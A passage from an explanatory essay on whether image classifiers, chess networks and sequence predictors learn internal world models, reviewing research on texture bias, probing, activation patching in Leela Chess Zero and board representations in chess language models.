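According to the researchers quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the skin-lesion classifier reacted to rulers because rulers were more common in their pictures of malignant lesions. Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a similar shortcut directly in 2019. They gave a commercial skin-cancer network pictures of the same 130 lesions with and without surgical ink marks on the surrounding skin. The network correctly classified about 84 percent of the benign lesions as benign without ink, but only about 46 percent with it. Since the lesions were the same, the ink must have caused the drop.

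The best-known evidence for everyday objects comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories with 48 textures to make 1,280 pictures, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognised when shown separately. People saw the same pictures for 0.3 seconds each.

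When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The figure was 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, and between 17.2 and 42.9 percent for the other three networks. Tests with silhouettes and line drawings had also suggested that networks rely less on shape than people do, but a network can fail on a line drawing simply because its training set had none.

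Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, keeping the labels, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81 percent of the time. Its top five guesses included the right class for 82.6 percent of ordinary photographs, while a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4 percent on the repainted ones.

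Ordinary photographs encourage the shortcut because many can be classified from small patches alone. A variant of ResNet-50 that can only use patches nine pixels wide, and so can't use how the parts of an object fit together, still reached 70 percent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, it reached 10 percent. The texture bias therefore depended on the training pictures and was not an inevitable result of training on labels.

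### Later networks and a better test

Those four networks date from 2012 to 2015. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, classified the same pictures by shape 87 percent of the time. It was also trained on labels, for about four billion images that Google had labelled semi-automatically, so the improvement didn't require giving up supervised learning.

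ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in size, data and architecture. Changing only the training objective has much less effect on the bias towards texture. In 2020, several of the researchers who made the elephant-skinned cat compared versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with and without labels, and most of the self-supervised versions favoured texture about as much as the supervised ones. The same year, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found that the way training images are cropped and distorted affects the bias more than the objective does. Small networks trained on labels in the ordinary way still favour texture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks mostly followed texture when tested on small ImageNet pictures altered so that shape and texture conflicted, and adding guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape.

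The test itself has problems, though. The usual score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts the pictures classified by shape and $n_t$ those classified by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8 percent accuracy on shapes and 2 percent on textures gets the same score as one with 80 and 20. A rising score can mean that a network has become worse at textures without getting any better at shapes.

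The result also depends on which answers the networks may give. Across many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks (the older design, which scans a picture with small filters), average accuracy was 20 percent for shape and 30 percent for texture when the networks had to choose from a short list of classes. When all classes were allowed, it was 4 percent for shape and 21 percent for texture. Based on those averages, shape would account for 40 percent of the combined total in the first case and 16 percent in the second. People also had trouble, and often disagreed about which textures the pictures contained.

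*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the conflicting texture in the background raised networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Masking the background leaves the object's outline intact, so it should hardly affect a measure of how well a network represents shape.

Kim and colleagues made one set of pictures that people could recognise by shape and another that they could recognise by texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet got 46 percent of the shapes and 63 percent of the textures right. The two sets contain different classes, so the gap is only a rough measure of preference, but these networks evidently can use shape. The original experiment is good evidence that they often don't use it when texture is available, but not that they have no information about shape.

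### Objects inside scene classifiers

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), Bolei Zhou and colleagues looked for facts that a network had learned but its labels left out. They trained the network on about 2.5 million photographs to name scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries. No label mentioned the objects in a scene. For each of many units, they took the pictures that activated it most and covered small patches one at a time to find which part of the picture the unit depended on. They then asked people what those parts had in common.

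In the early layers, units responded mostly to colours and textures. In the later layers, many responded to particular objects, such as beds, billiard tables and mountains. This seems to be because the objects in a room are a good guide to what kind of room it is. Zhou and colleagues removed pieces of bedroom photographs until the network could only just recognise the scene, and the bed remained in 87 percent of them.

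David Bau, Zhou and others added the causal test in 2020. In a newer scene classifier, they switched off the 20 of a layer's 512 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, and its accuracy on that class fell almost to chance. Some of the most important units responded to snow and mountain tops. By the definition used here, this is a small world model at the map grade.

A scene classifier with a unit that responds to beds may still be relying on shortcuts. Using a bed to identify a bedroom is itself a shortcut, and would mislead the network in a furniture shop. The unit also may not represent anything about beds beyond how they usually look.

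### When labels determine the hidden variables

Zhou and colleagues found object detectors but didn't show that label training has to produce them. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under certain conditions, training on labels must make the activations just before the last layer equal to all the hidden variables behind the pictures, multiplied by a fixed matrix. A linear probe could then read every one of those variables exactly.

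They assume that each picture comes about in two steps. The first step picks a class $c$, with all classes equally likely, and then a list $z$ of $d$ hidden numbers, which might stand for things like colour and size. Every list has length 1, so the lists lie on a sphere. Each class has a centre $v_c$ on that sphere, and the lists scatter around it according to

$$p(z \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa \langle v_c, z\rangle}$$

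The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The value $\kappa$, which is the same for every class, measures how tightly a class clusters. In the second step, a continuous function turns the list $z$ into the picture $x$, and different lists always give different pictures.

The network turns the picture into $d$ activations $f(x)$, and its last layer has a list of weights $w_c$ for each class. To reach the lowest possible loss, it must give every class its true probability. Comparing the probabilities of two classes, say cat and dog, and taking logarithms gives

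$$\langle w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}},\, f(x)\rangle = \kappa\,\langle v_{\text{cat}} - v_{\text{dog}},\, z\rangle$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, so each pair of classes gives an equation relating a weighted sum of activations to a weighted sum of hidden numbers. If there are at least $d+1$ classes and their centres differ in every direction, these equations imply that $f(x)$ is a linear function of $z$. With two hidden numbers, three classes are enough.

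The proof works because the labels carry graded information. A cat that looks slightly like a dog must get a slightly higher probability of being a dog, and enough of these comparisons determine the values of its hidden variables. In simulations with 100 classes, a linear read-out explained 99.8 percent of the variation in the hidden variables when there were 5, 97.2 percent when there were 10 and 82.1 percent when there were 20. With 5 variables but much tighter classes, it explained only 65.5 percent.

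Real datasets break several of the assumptions:

- **Equal classes.** Many datasets have far more pictures of some classes than of others, as Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge. This is probably the least serious problem, because unequal classes only add a constant to the equation above, and most classifiers have adjustable offsets that can absorb it.
- **The shape of the hidden space.** The possible orientations of an object in three dimensions don't form the kind of sphere that the proof assumes. Real classes also vary by different amounts.
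- **Pictures that determine everything.** A photograph doesn't show the back of a cat, and a small object nearby can look just like a large one far away.
- **Labels that depend on every variable.** If cats and dogs appear on the left of the picture equally often, position doesn't help to tell them apart, and the theorem doesn't require the network to represent it.

The proof also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss over all the pictures the process could produce, but a real network trains on a finite sample and can memorise some of it.

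The experiments go further than the theorem. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to name the shape of an object in artificial scenes, then used linear probes to predict other properties of the scenes. The correlation between predicted and true size was 0.99 using a convolutional network's activations and 0.21 using raw pixels. For viewing angle, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.04, respectively. On photographs of a real robot arm holding objects, they were 0.83 and 0.14 for horizontal position.

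But these datasets combine every shape with every size and position, so the label doesn't depend on the other variables. One has only three shapes, too few classes for the number of hidden variables. The theorem can't explain why the probes worked there. A likely alternative explanation is that convolutional networks preserve much of a picture's layout whatever they learn. Comparing them with untrained networks on these datasets would have tested that.

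Their ImageNet experiments did include untrained networks, and used people's notes on how each photograph differs from a typical one of its class. Linear probes on two label-trained networks, one of them a ResNet-50, predicted most of these differences better than chance, and often better than probes on the untrained networks did. These differences included unusual shape as well as unusual texture. ResNet-50, the type of network that classified the image by the elephant's skin, therefore holds some linearly readable information about shape.

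Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, are less encouraging about learning from a single task. Many different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well, so they ask which solution a network will learn if its inductive bias favours simple functions. They write all variables as bits and measure a function's complexity by the largest number of bits it has to multiply together. By this measure, computing the hidden variables first never reduces the total complexity of a single task compared with going straight from input to answer.

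A network trained on many tasks has to find the hidden variables only once and can then reuse them. Suppose there are 10 hidden bits and each task becomes one step simpler once the network has them. The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove then guarantees that sharing the hidden bits across tasks gives the simpler solution if there are more than $10^2 = 100$ tasks. A thousand ImageNet classes can be seen as a thousand yes-or-no tasks. That may be one reason why training on them produces richer internal representations than training on "benign or malignant", although real networks don't follow this measure of simplicity exactly.

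### Depth, surfaces and viewpoints

The label of a photograph rarely depends on how far away things are or which way their surfaces face. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), Mohamed El Banani and colleagues tested whether a range of trained image networks represent this information. They froze the networks and fitted probes to predict the depth and surface orientation at every pixel. They also took two views of the same object or room and checked whether the activations for a point in one view were closest to those for the same point in the other.

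DINOv2, a self-supervised network from Meta, and the image generator Stable Diffusion did best on depth and surface orientation. DeiT III, which was trained on ImageNet labels, did less well, and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, was among the weakest. The networks matched two views fairly well when the views were similar, but all of them, even DINOv2, got much worse as the camera moved further round. They seem to represent the surfaces visible from one viewpoint better than a lasting object with several sides. The depth probes were nonlinear networks trained on measured depths, so some of the accuracy may come from the probes.

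Models in the DINO family learn by comparing views of the same picture. One copy of the network gets a small crop, another gets a larger one, and the first learns to predict the second's summary. DINOv2 also masks some patches of the picture. Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025, with about seven billion weights and 1.7 billion training pictures. On a standard set of indoor scenes, a linear probe's typical depth error fell from about 0.37 metres with DINOv2 to 0.31 metres with DINOv3. DINOv3 also matched points across views somewhat better.

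The DINO family's lead over DeiT III can't be credited to the training objective, because the networks also differed in other ways. DeiT III learned from about 14 million labelled pictures and DINOv2 from 142 million selected ones, and the smaller DINOv2 networks learned by imitating the largest. Size also helps label-trained networks. Dehghani and colleagues predicted depth more accurately from ViT-22B's frozen activations than from those of their smaller networks.

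Mathilde Caron and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in the original DINO paper in 2021. They trained the same small vision transformer on the same ImageNet photographs with and without labels. They then measured how well the parts of each picture that the last layer weighted most overlapped with the outlines of the objects. The overlap was 45.9 percent for the self-supervised network, 27.3 percent for the supervised one and 22.0 percent for an untrained one. The training objective clearly affected where the objects' outlines showed up, though outlines in a picture don't show depth. Isolating the objective's effect on depth would require training a network of DINOv2's size on labels for the same 142 million pictures, most of which are unlabelled.

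### One skull, two networks

Probes can show that a network represents a fact, but not how well organised its internals are. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training produces badly organised internals even when the output is perfect. They studied tiny networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so running a network over all the coordinates draws one picture. Each unit's activations can also be drawn as a picture.

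Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 at a time. The program mutated the networks behind the chosen pictures to make the next generation, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in ordinary layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, with the skull's colours as the labels. The trained network's picture looks the same as the original skull.

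In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the mouth and the eyes. In the trained network, the units show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network may open the mouth wider or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing in several unconnected ways, here once for each side of the face, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They also looked at the main directions of variation and changed many weights at once, to check whether the order was there but hidden in combinations of units. Both checks gave much the same contrast.

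The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues think their internal differences would matter if the networks had to learn something new, such as another face, because the evolved network could build on its symmetry.

However, the experiment differs greatly from training an image classifier. Each network learned a single picture from training data that contained every pixel. It never had to predict anything it hadn't seen, so using the symmetry offered no advantage. The evolved network also had an unusual history. People had chosen its ancestors, symmetry appeared in them long before the skull did, and the program started with small networks and gradually added parts. Gradient descent may not be the cause either, since a 2011 experiment that evolved networks towards a fixed target picture produced larger and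 messier networks than the Picbreeder originals.

The paper's evidence about large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but every time it answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. OpenAI's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Separate mechanisms for different contexts would explain these mistakes, but so would patchy training data or a single mechanism that is sensitive to wording. GPT-4 no longer makes the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better coverage of the data may just hide the fracture. That's possible, but then only evidence from inside the networks can settle the matter.

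### Counting dots and counting fingers

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, supply some of that evidence for 46 image networks. They asked whether a network represents the step from two to three in the same way for dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each type of picture, they paired pictures of two with similar pictures of three and subtracted the activations in each pair. If the network represents the step as a direction, these differences should all point roughly the same way. They measured this with the cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They then compared the directions across types, which gives 12 comparisons. The results for one network of each kind were:

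| Network | What it learned to do | Cosine within a type | Cosine across types, where above chance | Comparisons above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Output the class label | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 | 4 of 12 |
| MAE | Fill in masked patches | 0.52–0.67 | 0.30–0.34 | 2 of 12 |
| DINOv3 | Match summaries of different views | 0.47–0.61 | 0.08–0.12 | 6 of 12 |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 12 of 12 |
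| SigLIP | Match pictures with captions | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 | 12 of 12 |

The supervised network has a clear direction for "one more" among dots and another among fingers, but the two directions are almost unrelated. This resembles a hypothetical example from Kumar and colleagues, in which a network counts bricks and apples by separate mechanisms. Self-supervised learning from pictures alone doesn't reliably fix this problem, since MAE and DINOv3 also fail many of the comparisons.

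CLIP and SigLIP do better, perhaps because their captions can use the word "three" for fingers, digits and spheres, whereas ImageNet's labels never specify a count. The networks also differ in their training data, so the objective may not fully explain the gap. The ranking depends on the concept, and MAE's directions for the change from clean to dirty agreed better across kitchens and other rooms than CLIP's did.

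Across all 46 networks, Sonthalia and colleagues found a direction for the step from two to three within every type of picture, but it carried over to another type in only 46.9 percent of comparisons. The figure was 18.3 percent for dry to wet and 81.7 percent for ancient to modern. In networks with stronger directions within types, the directions also tended to carry over more across types. Image classifiers therefore show a version of the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe, but its extent varies with the concept and the training. The comparison covers only the final activations, and finding two directions there doesn't prove that the network computes the count in two separate ways.

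A follow-up to the skull experiment suggests that gradient descent can produce tidier internals. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second small network alongside the first. It squeezes the first network's activations through a bottleneck of a few numbers and tries to rebuild them. The first network then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

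where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the rebuilding error and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the extra term favours them. A network trained in this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed visibly more regular units than one trained without it.

Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a small transformer that learns division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 96. In an ordinary run, the network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the ones it hadn't seen. With the extra term, the typical run needed about a twelfth as many steps. This is better evidence than the skull that regular internals help a network generalise, because the network was tested on unseen problems. Still, these problems all follow one exact rule, unlike photographs. A useful next experiment would be to add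 the same term to a photograph classifier and see whether its directions for counting dots and counting fingers converge.

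## Chess networks trained on labelled positions and on game records

Chess lets us compare the two kinds of training on one small world with exact rules. Supervised chess networks are usually trained on positions, each labelled by a program that has calculated where the moves lead. These networks are given the state of the board and have to work out the consequences of moves. Self-supervised networks get only the record of a game, such as "e4 e5 Nf3", and have to predict how it continues, so they first have to reconstruct the board from the moves.

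### Playing without search

Chess programs traditionally choose a move by searching through many possible sequences of moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can approximate the result of a search in a single pass. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest program of the time, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. These evaluations, which would have taken a single machine about 24 years, produced 15.3 billion labels, each an estimate of the chance of winning after a particular move. They sorted the estimates into 128 ranges and trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the correct range from a position and a move.

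The network rates every legal move, and a simple program plays the highest-rated one. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76 percent against them.) It found the entire solution to 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network can't be a look-up table.

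Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The set-up causes two other failures. The network gets only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. And every forced checkmate has the same label, a 100 percent chance of winning, whether it takes three moves or ten, so when several wins are available, the network may switch between them and never finish. To limit this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated all of its top five moves as certain wins, so Stockfish contributed slightly to the rating.

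Depth mattered too. Among small networks with equal numbers of weights, one with 16 layers solved 81.3 percent of a smaller puzzle set and one with 2 layers solved 54.7 percent, although one with 4 layers did worse than either. The 16-layer network may work through a line of play layer by layer, or it may just judge positions better, so playing strength alone doesn't show which grade of world model a network has.

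### Positions and rules outside the training data

The program offered the network only legal moves, so those games can't show whether the network had learned the rules. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to output Stockfish's preferred move, but allowed it to output illegal moves. They also deleted from its training data every position that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour.

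| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of the kind seen in training | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with the deleted kinds of position | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The starting positions are an easy test of the rules, because moving a pawn is legal whatever stands behind it, but a harsh test of judgment, because many first moves are about equally good. Whole games of Chess960 are more informative, and 99.4 percent of the network's moves in them were legal. In the puzzles with deleted kinds of position, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it shields its own king. The network handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece correctly.

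Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96 percent of its moves were legal. In tournaments against the five weakest levels of Stockfish, the network finished ahead of three of them at ordinary chess and one at Chess960. At Horde it came last, behind all five levels of a version of Stockfish made for variants, though it won 107 of its 500 games.

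The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over to new situations much better than its ability to choose good moves. The legal moves determine how the state can change, so knowing them is part of having a world model. The result doesn't refute Marcus, though, because most of these tests put familiar pieces on familiar squares in new combinations, whereas in Marcus's experiment one digit never varied during training.

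### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that combines a search with a neural network. The search tries out lines of play and spends more visits on moves that look promising. If it visits move $a$ in position $s$ a total of $N(a)$ times, the network's loss is

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log p_\theta(a \mid s)$$

If 600 of 800 visits go to one knight move, for example, the network should give that move a probability of 0.75. The program generates the training positions by playing against itself, so the whole process is reinforcement learning, but this step is supervised in form. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes Leela's later networks, Leela's makers wanted playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues wanted to distil a search into a network.

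The label covers only the next move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) asked whether the network also represents later moves. They studied it with search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and was trained on searches by an earlier version. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations for one square at a time.

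The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. For each puzzle, they made a second board with a small change that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. They then used activation patching, copying Leela's activations from the changed board to the original one square at a time. Across the puzzles, copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the player's second move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect of 0.55.

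They also found that one attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between positions (here, squares), often moves some of this information from the square of the later move to the square of the first, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe identified the square of the later move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

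The probe can't exclude the possibility that the network just marks h4 as a good square for attacking, without representing that a rook will go there. Another experiment makes this less likely. Many heads follow the moves of one type of piece. When Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the later square through the heads for the piece that would land there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what a rook on h4 would do before any rook is there, which is evidence for an orrery. The evidence comes from hard tactical positions and one line of play in each.

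Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. The fifth move still affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move was inaccurate, but it did better than one on an untrained network. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both.

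But the mechanism depends strongly on the type of position. The head that links the later move to the first matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first piece just moved to. In puzzles where all three moves go to different squares, no single head had much effect. Jenner and colleagues' selection favoured puzzles with such captures, which made up 83 percent of their set but 47 percent of the original collection. Leela may therefore have a good routine for sacrifices and a less organised method for other positions, which would fall far short of a simulator that can play out any line from any position.

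### Solutions that do not reach the output

A network can also compute the right line but play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each of Leela's layers directly into its output stage to see what it would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output.

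A middle layer could pick the right move by luck, since it favours checks and captures and many solutions are sacrifices. However, in 63 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution survived until the last half of the last layer. A probe could still read the later move from the activations with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that the network solved. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found also still lowered the probability of the right move.

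Sandmann and colleagues noticed that the late layers increasingly favour safe moves. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The labels don't seem to be the cause, because Leela's own search put 93 percent of its visits on the correct move in these positions. A preference for safety that works in most games apparently overrides the calculation in unusual ones.

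The problem can occur even without a long line of play. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which a newer Leela network gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8 percent) than an immediate checkmate (28.8 percent). They traced the error to parts of the network that gave too much weight to defence. They also found that the network evaluates different candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways. A bad move by Leela is therefore weak evidence that it failed to detect the good one.

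### Finding the pieces from game records

A record that gives each move as two squares, such as "f1b5", does not name the piece that moves. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer to predict such records and used the notation to test whether it tracked the pieces. They gave the network the start of an unseen game and the first half of the next move, for example "f1". If a bishop is on f1, the network should predict a square that the bishop can reach. If it predicts g1, which a bishop cannot reach from f1, it may have lost track of which kind of piece is on f1. If it predicts a square that another piece of the same colour occupies, it may have lost track of that piece.

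After training on 200,000 games, the network predicted a legal destination square 97.7 percent of the time for the piece that the player actually moved next and 91.9 percent for other movable pieces, up from 74.0 and 65.5 percent after 15,000 games. Some of the gap between the two groups of pieces probably reflects strategy, since the training games contain few pointless moves. The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into a game, so a correct prediction often depended on where a piece had moved much earlier. Limiting the input to the last 50 tokens, about 25 moves, lowered accuracy from 92.9 to 86.0 percent in a network trained on 50,000 games and from 97.7 to 95.8 percent in the one trained on 200,000.

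These tests measure only behaviour. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines the internal activations of a network with 50 million weights, trained to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. The network's moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time, and it scored 64 percent against Stockfish's weakest level, rated around 1300. Linear probes identified the contents of a square (one of twelve kinds of piece, or nothing) with 99.6 percent accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached 74.7 percent, which is high partly because at least half the squares are always empty.

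Karvonen then edited the network's internal representation of the board in 5,000 positions by subtracting the direction for a piece that the network was about to move, such as "my pawn on c2". The text of the game was left unchanged. If the edit worked, the network should play moves that are legal on a board without that piece. The share of its moves that were legal on that board rose from 40.5 to 92.0 percent.

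After the edit, only 85.4 percent of the network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 percent were legal only with the pawn gone, for example a queen moving onto c2. Those moves can't be explained by the network merely no longer moving the pawn, which could have raised the figure without changing its representation of the board. This suggests that later layers use the edited activations as a record of what stands on the square. However, the edit also made nearby pawns less distinct. Together, the edit and the probes are evidence that the network has a map of the board that affects its output. The network also updates this map after each move in the record, but that doesn't show that it can simulate future moves on its own.

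### Predicting weak players

Game records also contain information about the players. Karvonen's probes distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for probes on an untrained network. Karvonen then computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the network's average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games, and added it to the activations during play.

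In ordinary games against the weakest Stockfish, adding the vector raised the network's score only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9 percent. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the score from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. This is probably because random moves look like those of weak players, and the skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as weak. When the players seem weak, a weak move is a good prediction. Training on Stockfish's labels doesn't encourage a network to play badly in this way. For a network trained on game records, the players are part of the world that produced the data, much as the reviewer's mood was for the network with the sentiment neuron.

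### Games built to cause illegal moves

A network can have high average accuracy and still have gaps in its world model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on six collections of games and had each play Black against a program that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 networks made at least one illegal move.

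A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a hostile opponent, 67 percent against random moves and 17 percent against moves to which the network assigned high probability. One illegal move is enough to count against a whole game, so even a low error rate per move adds up. If 99.8 percent of a player's moves are legal and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 75 is $1 - 0.998^{75}$, or about 14 percent. The 97 percent rate is far higher, so the network's mistakes must cluster in positions that a hostile opponent can find.

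Another attack chose moves that made a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe decoded, this attack should have caused more illegal moves than random play. In the same network, it caused illegal moves in 54 percent of games, less often than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the probed board has no causal role in predicting the next move.

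The difference in layers may explain why this result seems to contradict Karvonen's edits. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. Karvonen edited single layers of a smaller, eight-layer network, whose moves fitted the edited board 85.5 percent of the time after an edit to the fifth layer but only 42.5 percent after an edit to the eighth, barely above the 41.0 percent without any edit. The network has presumably determined its move by the last layer, so any board information left there no longer affects the choice. Balogh and Jelasity's result is therefore weak evidence against a working map in the middle layers. The illegal moves, however, are strong evidence that any such map is incomplete.

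### What the targets leave out

The board in Karvonen's network is both learned and emergent by Li and colleagues' definition, because no linear function of the text gives the position and the network outputs only a character. Finding the board inside Leela would mean little, because the board is its input. The interesting finding in Leela is the later move, which appears in neither the input nor the label. Both networks recovered information used to produce their training data. Players look at the board before they move, and Leela's search had followed the later moves before it produced the label.

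It is less obvious why a network that predicts the next move should keep track of a rook that won't matter for another twenty moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give two reasons, tested partly on the board game Othello. Later predictions can use activations from earlier in the sequence, so training also shapes those activations for later use. The network also applies the same weights at every point in the sequence, so a feature that helps at one point tends to appear at others.

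In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, their own network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, solved 66.5 percent. The difference in playing strength between these networks is little evidence about supervised and self-supervised training as such, because Stockfish's labels rate how good each move is, while a game record contains only the moves somebody played.

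Comparing the same self-supervised network with and without labels is fairer. Toshniwal and colleagues named the moving piece in a random share of the training moves. With 15,000 games, this raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0 to 88.4 percent. With 200,000 games it made no real difference (97.7 percent without the names and 97.0 with them), so the network could by then learn enough from the moves alone. Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to output the whole board as well as the next move. For the network trained on 10 million random games, the hostile program still forced an illegal move about 97 percent of the time. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) instead makes the exact board the target and uses 10 million games to compare how well different network designs track it. A high score would show that a design can follow the pieces, but Balogh and Jelasity's result suggests that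 a network can learn to report the board without reliably using it to choose legal moves.

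## Networks trained on random sequences with a known hidden state

Researchers can compare a network with a perfect predictor if they train it on sequences from a small random process. They can't do this with a network trained on chess games, because nobody can calculate exactly how likely a player is to choose each move. The random process is usually a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a few states, moves between them at random and emits a symbol at each step. The network receives only the symbols, but the researchers can calculate the correct probability of every next symbol and work out what a perfect predictor has to represent.

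### What a perfect predictor has to remember

Suppose the hidden state is either A or B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise a 0. After each symbol, it keeps its value with probability 0.8. Before the first symbol, both states are equally likely. If the first symbol is a 1, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(A \mid 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

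The state may now switch, which lowers the probability of A to $0.82 \times 0.8 + 0.18 \times 0.2 \approx 0.69$. The next symbol is therefore a 1 with probability $0.69 \times 0.9 + 0.31 \times 0.2 \approx 0.68$.

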